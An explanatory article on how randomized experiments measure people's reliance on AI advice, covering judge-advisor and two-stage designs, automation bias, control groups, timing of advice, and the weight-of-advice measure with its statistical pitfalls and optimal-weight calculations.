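# Measuring Reliance on AI Advice in Randomized Decision Tasks

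## What reliance on AI advice is and how an experiment observes it

Reliance on AI advice is the degree to which a person lets an AI system's output determine or shift a decision that the person still makes. A doctor who changes a diagnosis after seeing a program's suggestion relies on it, and so does a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code. Psychologists and computer scientists study this behaviour in randomized experiments. In many of them, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and answers again, over several rounds.

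Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ran a typical experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A participant reads a hotel review, decides whether it is genuine or fake, and rates her confidence on a seven-point scale. Suppose she picks "genuine" and the screen then shows that the AI predicts "fake". She can keep her answer or change it, and she rates her confidence again. Each participant judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a fixed payment, which gave them some incentive to be accurate.

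Suppose she switches to "fake". The experimenter has her initial answer, the advice and her final answer, and can see that she moved to the AI's answer after reading it. If she had picked "fake" from the start, her final answer would show almost nothing about the AI's influence, because she already held that view. The initial answer therefore lets a researcher distinguish reliance on the AI from mere agreement with it.

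### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced this procedure in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* to study advice between people, before researchers used it with AI. They called the decision-maker the judge, the source of advice the advisor, and the arrangement the Judge-Advisor System (JAS), a name researchers still use. A judge-advisor experiment is one that uses this arrangement.

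Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that research on group decisions mostly looked at equals working towards a joint answer, while research on individual decisions looked at one person alone with a problem. Neither covers someone who consults a lawyer or a financial advisor, because more than one person takes part but only one decides and bears responsibility for the result. The judge-advisor experiment keeps these unequal roles and removes most other social features of the situation. The judge forms an opinion without outside influence, receives the advice, and gives a final answer, usually for several problems in a row.

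In many of these studies, no advisor was present. Judges saw computer-generated numbers or answers that people had given in earlier experiments. Sniezek herself later objected, with colleagues, that an absent advisor cannot react to the judge or try to persuade the judge. This is a serious problem for research on human advice, but it matters much less for an AI that outputs a single label, since such a program would not react anyway. That may be part of why the design was so easy to apply to AI. The objection does apply to chatbots, because their answers depend on what the user writes.

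*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) shows the current form of this experiment. Participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction about them, and rated their own confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to identify the features the AI had highlighted before giving a final prediction and a new confidence rating. Without this check, a participant who never read the advice would look the same as one who considered and rejected it.

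Researchers call this a two-stage design. In a one-stage design, the advice appears together with the case, and nobody records an initial answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found a two-stage procedure in 20 of them. That share probably overstates how common the design is in the field, because the review included only studies that measured whether reliance was appropriate, and some of the usual measures of that need an initial answer.

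### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Another line of research grew up around cockpits, ships and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave it much of its vocabulary. Misuse, in their terms, is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, often after an alarm has gone off falsely too many times. (They also wrote of abuse, by which they meant designers and managers automating a job without thinking about the people left to do the rest of it.)

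*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Studies of AI advice mostly use the terms over-reliance, for following wrong advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice.

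Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own checking. It can produce omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence in plain view. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

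Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, the aided group still gave more correct responses because the aid was usually right. Their reliance on the aid is odd because they underestimated it, putting its accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%.

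In a judge-advisor experiment, people must work through each case before they receive any advice, so researchers cannot observe whether someone stops looking because the aid gives no alert. Researchers could observe this in the flight experiment, but they recorded no initial answers, so they had to infer the aid's influence by comparing groups or from cases where the gauges plainly contradicted the aid.

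Alberdi et al. cautioned in 2009 that the word "over-reliance" can suggest a misunderstanding of why people err with computer support. Several mechanisms may produce the same error, and the favoured remedies, such as more training, do not address all of them. It is safest to read the term as a description of what a person did, without assuming why.

### Reliance is not trust

Reliance is a behaviour, and trust is an attitude that can lead to it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Their account follows a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

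Trust and reliance often don't go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Schemmer and colleagues describe a customer who does not trust a bank advisor but decides that following the advice is still the best option available.

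An experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is an example of trust without reliance. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some talked the decision over with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as clearly more trustworthy than the human advisors, but the three groups' donations did not differ significantly.

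This case is slightly untidy because, when advisors named an amount, the chatbot and the humans suggested nearly the same sum on average, around £36. People who followed every suggestion would therefore have chosen similar amounts on average, whichever advisor they had. The evidence that talking to the chatbot made no difference compared with talking to nobody was also weak. Still, the experiment does establish that a large gap in trust ratings can occur without a visible gap in decisions.

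Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report a case of the opposite kind. Students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In one condition, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, yet students still ended up with its answer to a fifth question 61% of the time. When the researchers then asked these students how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the average rating was 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 7. Guessing no doubt explains some of the 61%, since the students had felt unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers put the rate of switching by chance at around 40% for such questions. The rest is hard to reconcile with the students' low rating of how likely they were to follow the chatbot.

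Similarly, the students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they relied on AI systems even though they doubted the systems' competence. They described the opposite pattern with human experts.

A questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated with following the AI's recommendations at r = .425, so they accounted for only about 18% (r²) of the variation in how much people followed the advice.

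Even a much stronger correlation would not let ratings show when a person relied on the AI, because people rate a system once and decide case by case. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." The AI was right on eight of the 16 reviews. A participant who followed it only on those eight could give the same answers as one who followed it only on the eight it got wrong. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether a person's reliance was appropriate. Ratings are still worth collecting, because they may help explain behaviour that a researcher has observed.

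### Random assignment, control groups and ground truth

In random assignment, chance decides which participants get which version of the task. People who choose to consult an AI may be busier or less sure of themselves than those who don't. Random assignment spreads such differences across the groups so that they are not mistaken for an effect of the advice.

A control group does the same task without the factor under study. Maier and colleagues studied the effect of advice, so their control group had no advisor. Schemmer and colleagues studied the effect of explanations, so their control group received the AI's advice without the explanations.

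Ground truth is the correct answer to each case, which the researchers know independently of the participant and the AI. The hotel reviews have a ground truth because crowd workers wrote the fake ones for the purpose. The charity decision has no ground truth, so Maier and colleagues could measure whether advice changed people's decisions, but no experiment of that kind can show whether the change was an improvement.

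### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

Developers commonly test a model by giving it a fixed set of questions and scoring its answers, but the score does not measure how well the model's users will decide. In an invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right on 80 and a person working alone is right on 60. Both are right on 50 cases, only the AI is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10.

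Now let the person see the AI's answers, and assume that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. The 40 cases of disagreement then settle everything:

| What the person does when the AI disagrees | Correct final answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows the AI only when it is right | 90 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Never follows the AI | 60 |
| Follows the AI only when it is wrong | 50 |

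The model and its score of 80 are the same in every row. Real people will fall somewhere between these extremes, and only an experiment with people can show where.

With a chatbot, the advice itself can also change. Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself 20 times, and it gave the full £97 to charity every time. When the same model named a sum in conversation with participants, it suggested less than £37 on average. Someone who had tested only the model would have expected it to advise people to donate the full amount.

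An experimenter therefore has four questions. How far do people follow the AI's advice? Do they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong? How much worse do they do with wrong advice than with no advice? And do people with the AI do better than the AI alone on the same cases? In the invented example, the AI alone scores 80, so a person could improve from 60 to 75 with its help, a large gain by most standards, and still do worse than the AI.

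## Choosing the groups to compare and when to show the advice

A study of reliance can compare up to five sets of results: people with no advice, people with ordinary AI advice, people whose AI advice contains deliberate errors, people who receive the same advice attributed to a human, and the AI alone. Few studies need all five, and the choice depends on the research question. Researchers can easily run one comparison and draw a conclusion that only a different comparison could support.

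### What each comparison can show

The most basic comparison is between people who get AI advice and people who get none. If the study assigns people to these groups at random, the difference in their scores is the average effect of receiving advice of that quality on those cases.

That difference does not measure reliance. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw the AI's recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet they picked the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. Someone who looked only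 at decision quality might have concluded that the physicians ignored the AI.

Comparing error-free advice with flawed advice shows how much the errors lower performance, but not whether flawed advice is worse than none. Suppose people score 85 with error-free advice and 65 with flawed advice. The flawed advice helps them if they would score 60 unaided, but harms them if they would score 75. Skitka and colleagues could show harm in their flight simulation because students without the aid faced the same events. A study that only compares flawed advice with no advice doesn't show how much people would gain if developers fixed the errors.

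To test whether people treat advice differently because it comes from an AI, a researcher can give two groups identical advice and tell one group that a person wrote it. In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues paired some decision-makers with a real human adviser and others with a chatbot. This is a reasonable way to test which adviser is more persuasive, but the advisers also wrote different things, so any difference can't be attributed to the label alone. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a test that better isolates the label's effect. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked, and they were told the source in only half of the cases. Comparing their responses to the AI's marks with and without the label shows that effect, as long as the labelled cases are chosen at random.

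The AI-alone baseline needs no extra participants. It shows whether people using the AI do better or worse than the AI does alone, but not whether the AI helped them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore measure complementarity against the better of two scores, the human's alone and the AI's alone. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment with both baselines. Some of its 1,096 crowdworkers received no advice, and the researchers scored the algorithm on the same cases that one of the advised groups judged.

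Comparing the AI with unaided people on the same cases is very important, because which one does better can depend on the cases. By a retrospective estimate, the sepsis AI chose better treatments overall than the clinicians who had treated 6,928 real patients. But on the difficult cases in the experiment, always following its recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time, well below the rate for unaided physicians.

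### Two-stage and one-stage designs

A two-stage design records an initial answer before the advice appears, and a one-stage design does not.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as a conditional probability:

Pr(final answer = AI's answer | initial answer ≠ AI's answer)

The calculation covers only cases of initial disagreement, which a researcher with a one-stage design cannot identify.

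A no-advice group makes it possible to estimate how often advice changes decisions across the whole group, but not which people changed theirs. The sepsis experiment used a one-stage design, but each physician also judged one randomly chosen case without advice. Decisions matched the AI's plan 26.8% of the time with advice and 8.0% without it, so the advice raised the match rate by 18.8 percentage points. If no physician avoided a plan because the AI had recommended it, that increase came from the 92% of decisions in which physicians would otherwise have chosen something else. The advice therefore led physicians to switch to the AI's plan in about one in five of those decisions.

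The two-stage design has a different weakness. People who have committed to an answer may cling to it or not want to reopen a case they regard as finished. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes a trade-off in which making people think before they see the advice may reduce over-reliance but may also increase under-reliance. The one-stage design also resembles much real use, because many tools show their output straight away.

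### Experiments that varied the timing

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) tested how the timing of advice affected 531 crowdworkers. The workers read short descriptions of offenders and estimated how likely each one was to be rearrested within three years. They judged 14 cases without help, then 25 with a statistical risk tool that was about 66% accurate. The study randomly assigned each worker to see the tool's estimate either immediately or only after answering.

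The researchers expected people who saw the tool's estimate at once to stay closer to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Instead, final estimates were on average 16.1 percentage points away from the tool's in this one-stage group and 13.3 points away in the two-stage group. Accuracy was almost identical, at 57.4% and 57.6%.

The workers also made a yes-or-no prediction about each offender. In both groups, these matched the tool's prediction 65.4% of the time. With only the one-stage group, a researcher might take that figure for heavy reliance. The two-stage group's initial predictions, however, already matched the tool's 61.7% of the time, so most of the agreement existed before anyone saw the advice. (The screen showed the tool's percentage but not its yes-or-no prediction, which may have made people less likely to change theirs.)

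*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists agreed with AI advice more when they saw it immediately. Nineteen radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output at once, and eight saw it after making a provisional diagnosis. The researchers balanced the groups for experience but do not report random assignment, so this is weaker evidence than the crowdworker experiment.

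The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-stage group and 89% in the two-stage group. Because the AI flagged only 11% of the possible findings, a radiologist who reported none would also have matched it 89% of the time. Agreement on the flagged findings is more informative, and it was 71% in the one-stage group and 65% in the two-stage group. Radiologists in the two-stage group revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had initially disagreed with the AI.

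On the findings with the most dependable ground truth, the one-stage group, which followed the AI more closely, was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) but less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are imprecise because there were so few radiologists.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The crowdworkers who answered first moved closer to the tool's advice only on a sliding scale, where a person can shift a few points without changing her overall view. On the yes-or-no question, timing made no difference to agreement with the tool, and the radiologists' diagnoses were all yes-or-no decisions. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and tools.

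With a chatbot, timing can change the advice itself. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomized sessions of up to five physicians to consult a customized GPT-4 either from the start or after answering alone. Among the 70 physicians, those who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who first answered alone scored 82%. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval included an advantage of almost eight points for consulting the AI first.

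Physicians in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot afterwards. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently, but its output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An experimenter can prevent initial answers from influencing the advice by recording them outside the conversation.

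*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a much larger effect of timing. Its 130 participants answered two brain teasers that tend to produce a wrong intuitive answer. People without help got 33% right, those with ChatGPT available at once got 49%, and those who could first try alone got 67%. However, ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores, and the experiment cannot show that answering first made people better at judging advice. Participants also had to click on a prompt to see any advice, and those who could answer first used about twice as many prompts (1.33 against 0.63 on average), so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the advice more often.

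Neither order is reliably better across these experiments, and a result from a two-stage design may not hold for a product that shows its advice immediately.

### Using the same people or different people

Each participant works under one condition in a between-person design and under several in a within-person design. Comparing participants with themselves largely cancels out differences in skill, so a within-person study needs fewer people. The sepsis experiment combined the two designs by varying the format of the advice between physicians and also giving each physician an unaided case.

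A within-person design risks carry-over, in which one condition affects behaviour in the next. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which participants judged four health claims with AI help and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. Because help always came first, fatigue, practice or a lingering effect of the AI may have contributed to the change. The researchers shuffled the claims, but they would have had to randomize the order of the conditions to solve this problem.

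Repeating the same cases also makes it hard to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then diagnosed them again on the same day with a language model's suggestions. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. No group diagnosed the cases twice without the model, so we don't know how much the second look contributed. The same problem applies to the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial who answered first, because their initial answers, which scored 75%, served as the no-AI baseline.

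A washout period is a gap between sessions that is meant to let participants forget the cases. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* combines a washout period with a crossover design, in which participants switch conditions. Nine readers examined two sets of brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, with AI help on one set in the first session and on the other set in the second.

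If researchers cannot vary the order of the aided and unaided sessions, they can choose the order that works against the result they hope for. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, physicians read the scans with AI first and without it three weeks later. The researchers reasoned that if physicians still remembered the cases, their unaided readings would improve and the AI would look less useful.

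A washout period achieves little if researchers then remind people of their earlier answers. The readers in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* waited four weeks, but then saw their original classifications alongside the AI's output. The study can show how they revised an earlier judgment, but not how they would have read the mammograms with AI from the start.

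### Optional advice and analysis by assigned group

An experimenter can show the advice to everyone or let people decide whether to open it. Optional advice is often more realistic, but people who open it may differ from those who don't, even when groups are assigned at random. The safest comparison keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they looked at the advice. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis, and it measures the effect of offering advice.

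Suppose offering advice raises a group's average score by 4 points, and 40% of the group open the advice. The average effect on those who opened it is 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points, provided the offer had no effect on the others and nobody in the control group had access to the advice.

Sorting people by their behaviour can change the result. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who consulted the AI first were 57 seconds faster per case, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers removed six physicians from the other group who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Hussein Keke and colleagues excluded 17 people whose reported use of ChatGPT did not match their recorded use. Because this behaviour came after random assignment, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

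Practical problems can also undo random assignment. Jones and colleagues moved participants to the chatbot group if no human partner appeared within three minutes, and these participants made up 47% of that group. If people who take part at quiet times differ from others, the two groups differ too.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out a design in which participants in some rounds must enter a code before a time limit to see an AI's recommendation. This lets researchers separate the decision to seek advice from the effect of receiving it.

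### Payment for accuracy

Participants with nothing at stake may accept advice just to finish sooner, so many experimenters pay for correct answers. In the re-arrest study, Fogliato and colleagues paid $1.50 for completing the survey and a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy over 25 cases. The bonus depended on the yes-or-no prediction for 12 cases and on the Brier score for the other 13. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 for none. A person who believes the risk is 30% gets the best expected score by stating 30%.

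In the two-stage group, only final answers counted towards the bonus, but the researchers did not tell the workers this. People who know that their initial answers earn nothing may enter them carelessly, and their later corrections would look like reliance on the AI.

Payment does not guarantee careful work. The median time per assessment was 10 seconds, and only about a third of the workers always made yes-or-no predictions that matched their own probability estimates. The study did not vary the payment, so it cannot show how much payment affected reliance.

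The table gives the smallest design for each question, assuming random assignment wherever there is more than one group.

| Research question | Smallest design |
|---|---|
| Does offering AI advice change the quality of decisions? | A no-advice group and an AI-advice group |
| How often do people abandon their own answer for the AI's? | One two-stage group, plus a group that answers twice without advice to account for second thoughts |
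| What do errors in the advice cost? | An error-free group and a flawed-advice group, with the same cases |
| Is flawed advice worse than none? | A no-advice group and a flawed-advice group, with the same cases |
| Do people treat advice differently when they think a human gave it? | Two groups with identical advice and different labels |
| Do people with AI outperform the AI alone? | One AI-advice group and the AI's score on the same cases |
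| Do people with AI outperform both the AI alone and people alone? | The same, plus a no-advice group |
| Does answering first change how people use the advice? | A one-stage group and a two-stage group |

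## Measuring advice use in numerical estimates

When the answer to a question is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the AI's advice. Experimenters usually measure how far she moves with the weight of advice (WOA), a ratio that Harvey and Fischer used in a 1997 study of advice between people:

WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, sees the AI's estimate of 300, and changes her guess to 240. She raised her guess by 40, and the AI's estimate was 100 above her first guess, so her weight of advice (WOA) is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. It would be 0 if she had kept her own guess and 1 if she had adopted the AI's. WOA is also the weight of the AI's estimate in her final guess, since 240 is 60% of 200 plus 40% of 300. Calculating it requires an initial estimate, so it only works in a two-stage design.

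### Where the ratio breaks down

WOA is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. Researchers have to leave these cases out, although the advice may have had some effect. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* raises the possibility that people in a sense use advice even when they give it no weight. For example, someone who learns that the AI arrived at her own number may become more confident in it, and only a confidence rating would show that.

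A near match between the initial estimate and the advice is more misleading than an exact match, because it produces a result that looks usable. If the initial estimate is 298, the advice 300 and the final estimate 310, WOA is 12 ÷ 2 = 6. If the other nine people in the group each have a WOA of 0.4, the group's average is 0.96, and a reader would conclude that people adopted the advice almost completely.

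WOA can also fall below 0, when someone moves away from the advice, or rise above 1, when they move past it. Some of these values come from typing errors or second thoughts. Others may be deliberate, since someone who thinks the AI's estimates tend to be too low has good reason to go above them.

A common remedy is to clip the values, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) does this. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* drops every round in which the advice was less than five units from the initial estimate, then clips the remaining values.

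Clipping can make it look as though people used advice that they ignored. Suppose three people start at 200, receive advice of 210 and ignore it, but their second answers vary randomly and come out at 195, 200 and 205. Their WOA values are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correctly average 0. Clipping raises the −0.5 to 0, so the average becomes 0.17. Dropping the negative value instead makes it 0.25.

Dropping cases where the person's initial estimate was close to the advice is safer in one respect, because the person made that estimate before seeing the advice, so the rule cannot remove people for how they reacted to it. But the result describes only cases where the two were further apart. Whichever rule researchers use, they should choose it before they see the data and check whether another rule changes the result.

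### What an average can hide

An average WOA of 0.4 can mean that each person moved 40% of the way toward the AI's number. It can also mean that, out of ten people, four ignored the advice, four moved halfway and two adopted the AI's number.

Real data look more like the second case. Bednarik and Schultze, in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which people picked one of the two numbers outright in close to half of cases, took the midpoint in about a fifth, and used some other weight in the rest.

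The mixture matters because people with the same average WOA can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose a person and an AI make independent errors, each with an average squared error of 1. If she always takes the midpoint, her average WOA is 0.5, and her average squared error falls to 0.5 because the two errors partly cancel. If she instead keeps her own number half the time and adopts the AI's the other half, without knowing which is closer, her average WOA is still 0.5 but her average squared error stays at 1.

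The median limits the effect of extreme values such as the 6 above, but it does not solve this problem. If six people in ten ignore the advice and four adopt it completely, the mean is 0.4 and the median is 0. Neither number shows that there are two distinct groups, but a histogram would.

### Alternatives to the ratio

A simple alternative is to measure how far the final estimate lies from the advice. Fogliato and colleagues did this when they compared workers' estimates of re-arrest with the risk tool's. This measure needs no initial estimate and avoids dividing by a number close to zero, but a small distance can mean either that the person moved a long way towards the advice or that they started close to it.

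In the first two experiments of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants' predictions were no closer to those of a simple, transparent model than to those of an opaque one. Distance alone could have hidden a difference in how much participants revised their views, so the researchers ran a third experiment that also measured weight of advice (WOA).

Researchers can also report the shift itself, the final estimate minus the initial one, in sweets, pounds or percentage points. This is easy to understand, but a shift of 40 means something different when the initial estimate was 50 away from the advice than when it was 400 away.

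Regression keeps the idea of a weight without dividing case by case. It looks for the single weight w that best fits all the data in this equation:

final − initial = w × (advice − initial) + error

As *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* explains, the least-squares solution is an average of the individual WOA values, weighted by each case's squared gap. Of the two cases from earlier, one has a gap of 100 and a WOA of 0.4, and the other has a gap of 2 and a WOA of 6. Their plain average WOA is 3.2, but the regression weight is (100² × 0.4 + 2² × 6) ÷ (100² + 2²), or about 0.402.

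The drawback is that cases with large gaps now dominate, and people may treat distant advice differently. Earlier studies found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* argues that those studies were poorly designed to test this, and Rebholz (2023) describes the relationship as an inverted U, with the highest weights at intermediate distances. If weight does depend on distance, the same people could give two AI systems different weights merely because one system's advice tends to be further from their estimates.

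Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose a fuller version. Their model predicts the final estimate from the initial estimate and the advice, and lets the weight vary:

final = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial + error

w = average weight + this person's deviation + this question's deviation

Researchers can add further terms to the second line, such as one for the effect of telling people that the advice came from an AI. The model can also include several pieces of advice at once, which the simple ratio cannot. It can also handle the person who went from 298 to 310. With a weight of 0.4, the model predicts a final estimate of 298.8 and treats the other 11.2 as error. But it still describes each person by a typical weight, so someone who alternates between ignoring and adopting the advice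 will look like someone who compromises.

None of these methods can distinguish people who rely on the advice from people who revise their estimates on their own. Suppose the jar holds 290 sweets. A person guesses 200, ignores the AI's estimate of 300, looks at the jar again and settles on 270. Her WOA is 0.7, although the advice did not influence her. When advice is accurate, a second guess that is closer to the truth also tends to be closer to the advice.

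A control group can show how large this problem is. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), participants who received no advice also gave an initial and a final estimate for every question. With such data, a researcher can calculate the control group's WOA using advice it never saw, and compare it with the WOA of people who saw that advice.

### The weight that gives the most accurate estimate

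WOA measures how much weight a person gave the advice. To judge whether that was too much or too little, a researcher needs to know the best weight, which depends on how accurate the person and the AI are.

If she gives the advice a weight of w, the error in her final estimate is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the AI's. Assume that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The variance of the final error, which here is its average squared size, is then:

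V(w) = (1 − w)² × var(person) + w² × var(advice)

This is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − w) × var(person) + 2w × var(advice) = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight:

w* = var(person) ÷ (var(person) + var(advice))

Suppose her typical error (the standard deviation, or square root of the variance) is 30 sweets and the AI's is 15. The variances are 900 and 225, so the best weight on the AI's estimate is 900 ÷ 1,125 = 0.8. The combined estimate has a typical error of 13.4 sweets, which is lower than the AI's alone. Even a much less accurate person can improve on the AI's estimate, as long as her errors are independent of the AI's.

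The table repeats the calculation for three AI systems and adds the typical error of someone who always uses a weight of 0.4. Her own typical error is 30 in all three cases.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Typical final error at the best weight | Typical final error at a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.8 | 13.4 | 19.0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 26.8 | 30.0 |

A WOA of 0.4 is much too low for the first AI and close to ideal for the second. With the third, her error is the same as it was without advice. So no single WOA is appropriate for every AI, and a rise in WOA after a change to the AI's interface is not necessarily an improvement.

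The formula changes if the errors are correlated, as they may be when a person and an AI judge the jar from the same misleading photograph. With cov for the covariance of the errors (their correlation times the two standard deviations), the best weight becomes:

w* = (var(person) − cov) ÷ (var(person) + var(advice) − 2 × cov)

For the first AI in the table, a correlation of 0.2 between the person's errors and the AI's raises the best weight from 0.8 to 0.86. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, so the person should adopt the AI's number. Above 0.5, the best weight exceeds 1 because when the AI errs, the person tends to err in the same direction by more, so the truth tends to lie beyond the advice. A WOA above 1 can therefore reflect good judgment, which is another reason to be careful with clipping.

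Bias in the AI, by contrast, lowers the best weight. If the first AI also guesses 20 sweets too high on average, and the person's errors are independent and unbiased, the square of that bias (400) is added to the AI's variance in the formula. The best weight drops to 900 ÷ 1,525, or 0.59.

An experimenter who knows the true answers can estimate all these quantities from the initial estimates and the advice. The participant usually can't, and may not even know how good the AI is. *Context of advice* notes that researchers are also often unsure which weight would be right in a given experiment. It therefore mainly compares how much weight people give advice under different conditions, and doesn't claim to know exactly how far they fall short of the right weight.

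Bednarik and Schultze worked out mathematically what happens when people misjudge how accurate they are compared with their adviser. They compared three strategies: taking the midpoint, choosing the source that seems better, and weighting the two estimates by their perceived accuracy. Weighting is best if a person knows the true ratio of the error variances, but a person who misjudges that ratio may do better with a simpler strategy.

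Suppose the person overestimates her accuracy relative to the AI's by a factor of three, measured as a ratio of error variances. If she and the AI are equally accurate, with typical errors of 30, she will give the advice a weight of 0.25, and her typical error will be 23.7, compared with 21.2 for the midpoint. If the AI's typical error is 15 and hers is still 30, she will give the advice a weight of 0.57, and her typical error will be 15.5. This is lower than the midpoint's error of 16.8 but higher than the 15 she would get by adopting the AI's number.

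Over a wide range of conditions, weighting also did better than a mixed strategy of taking the midpoint unless one source seemed at least three times as accurate, and then using that source alone. This is mainly because choosing the wrong source produces large errors, whereas a poor weight still gives the better source some influence. The analysis assumes independent, unbiased errors, which would not hold for an AI that shares people's blind spots.

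### Why researchers say that people underweight advice

The best weight to give advice from one randomly chosen peer is usually about 0.5, because neither person is expected to be more accurate. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. Harvey and Fischer's 1997 study was among the first to find that people use advice too little. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this tendency egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). They measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and what people would pay for it in a fourth. They also found that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

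Later research has supported the basic finding, which Schultze and colleagues describe as very robust. One explanation, which *Seeking advice* attributes to Yaniv, is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate better than the reasons behind the adviser's. Overconfidence may also contribute.

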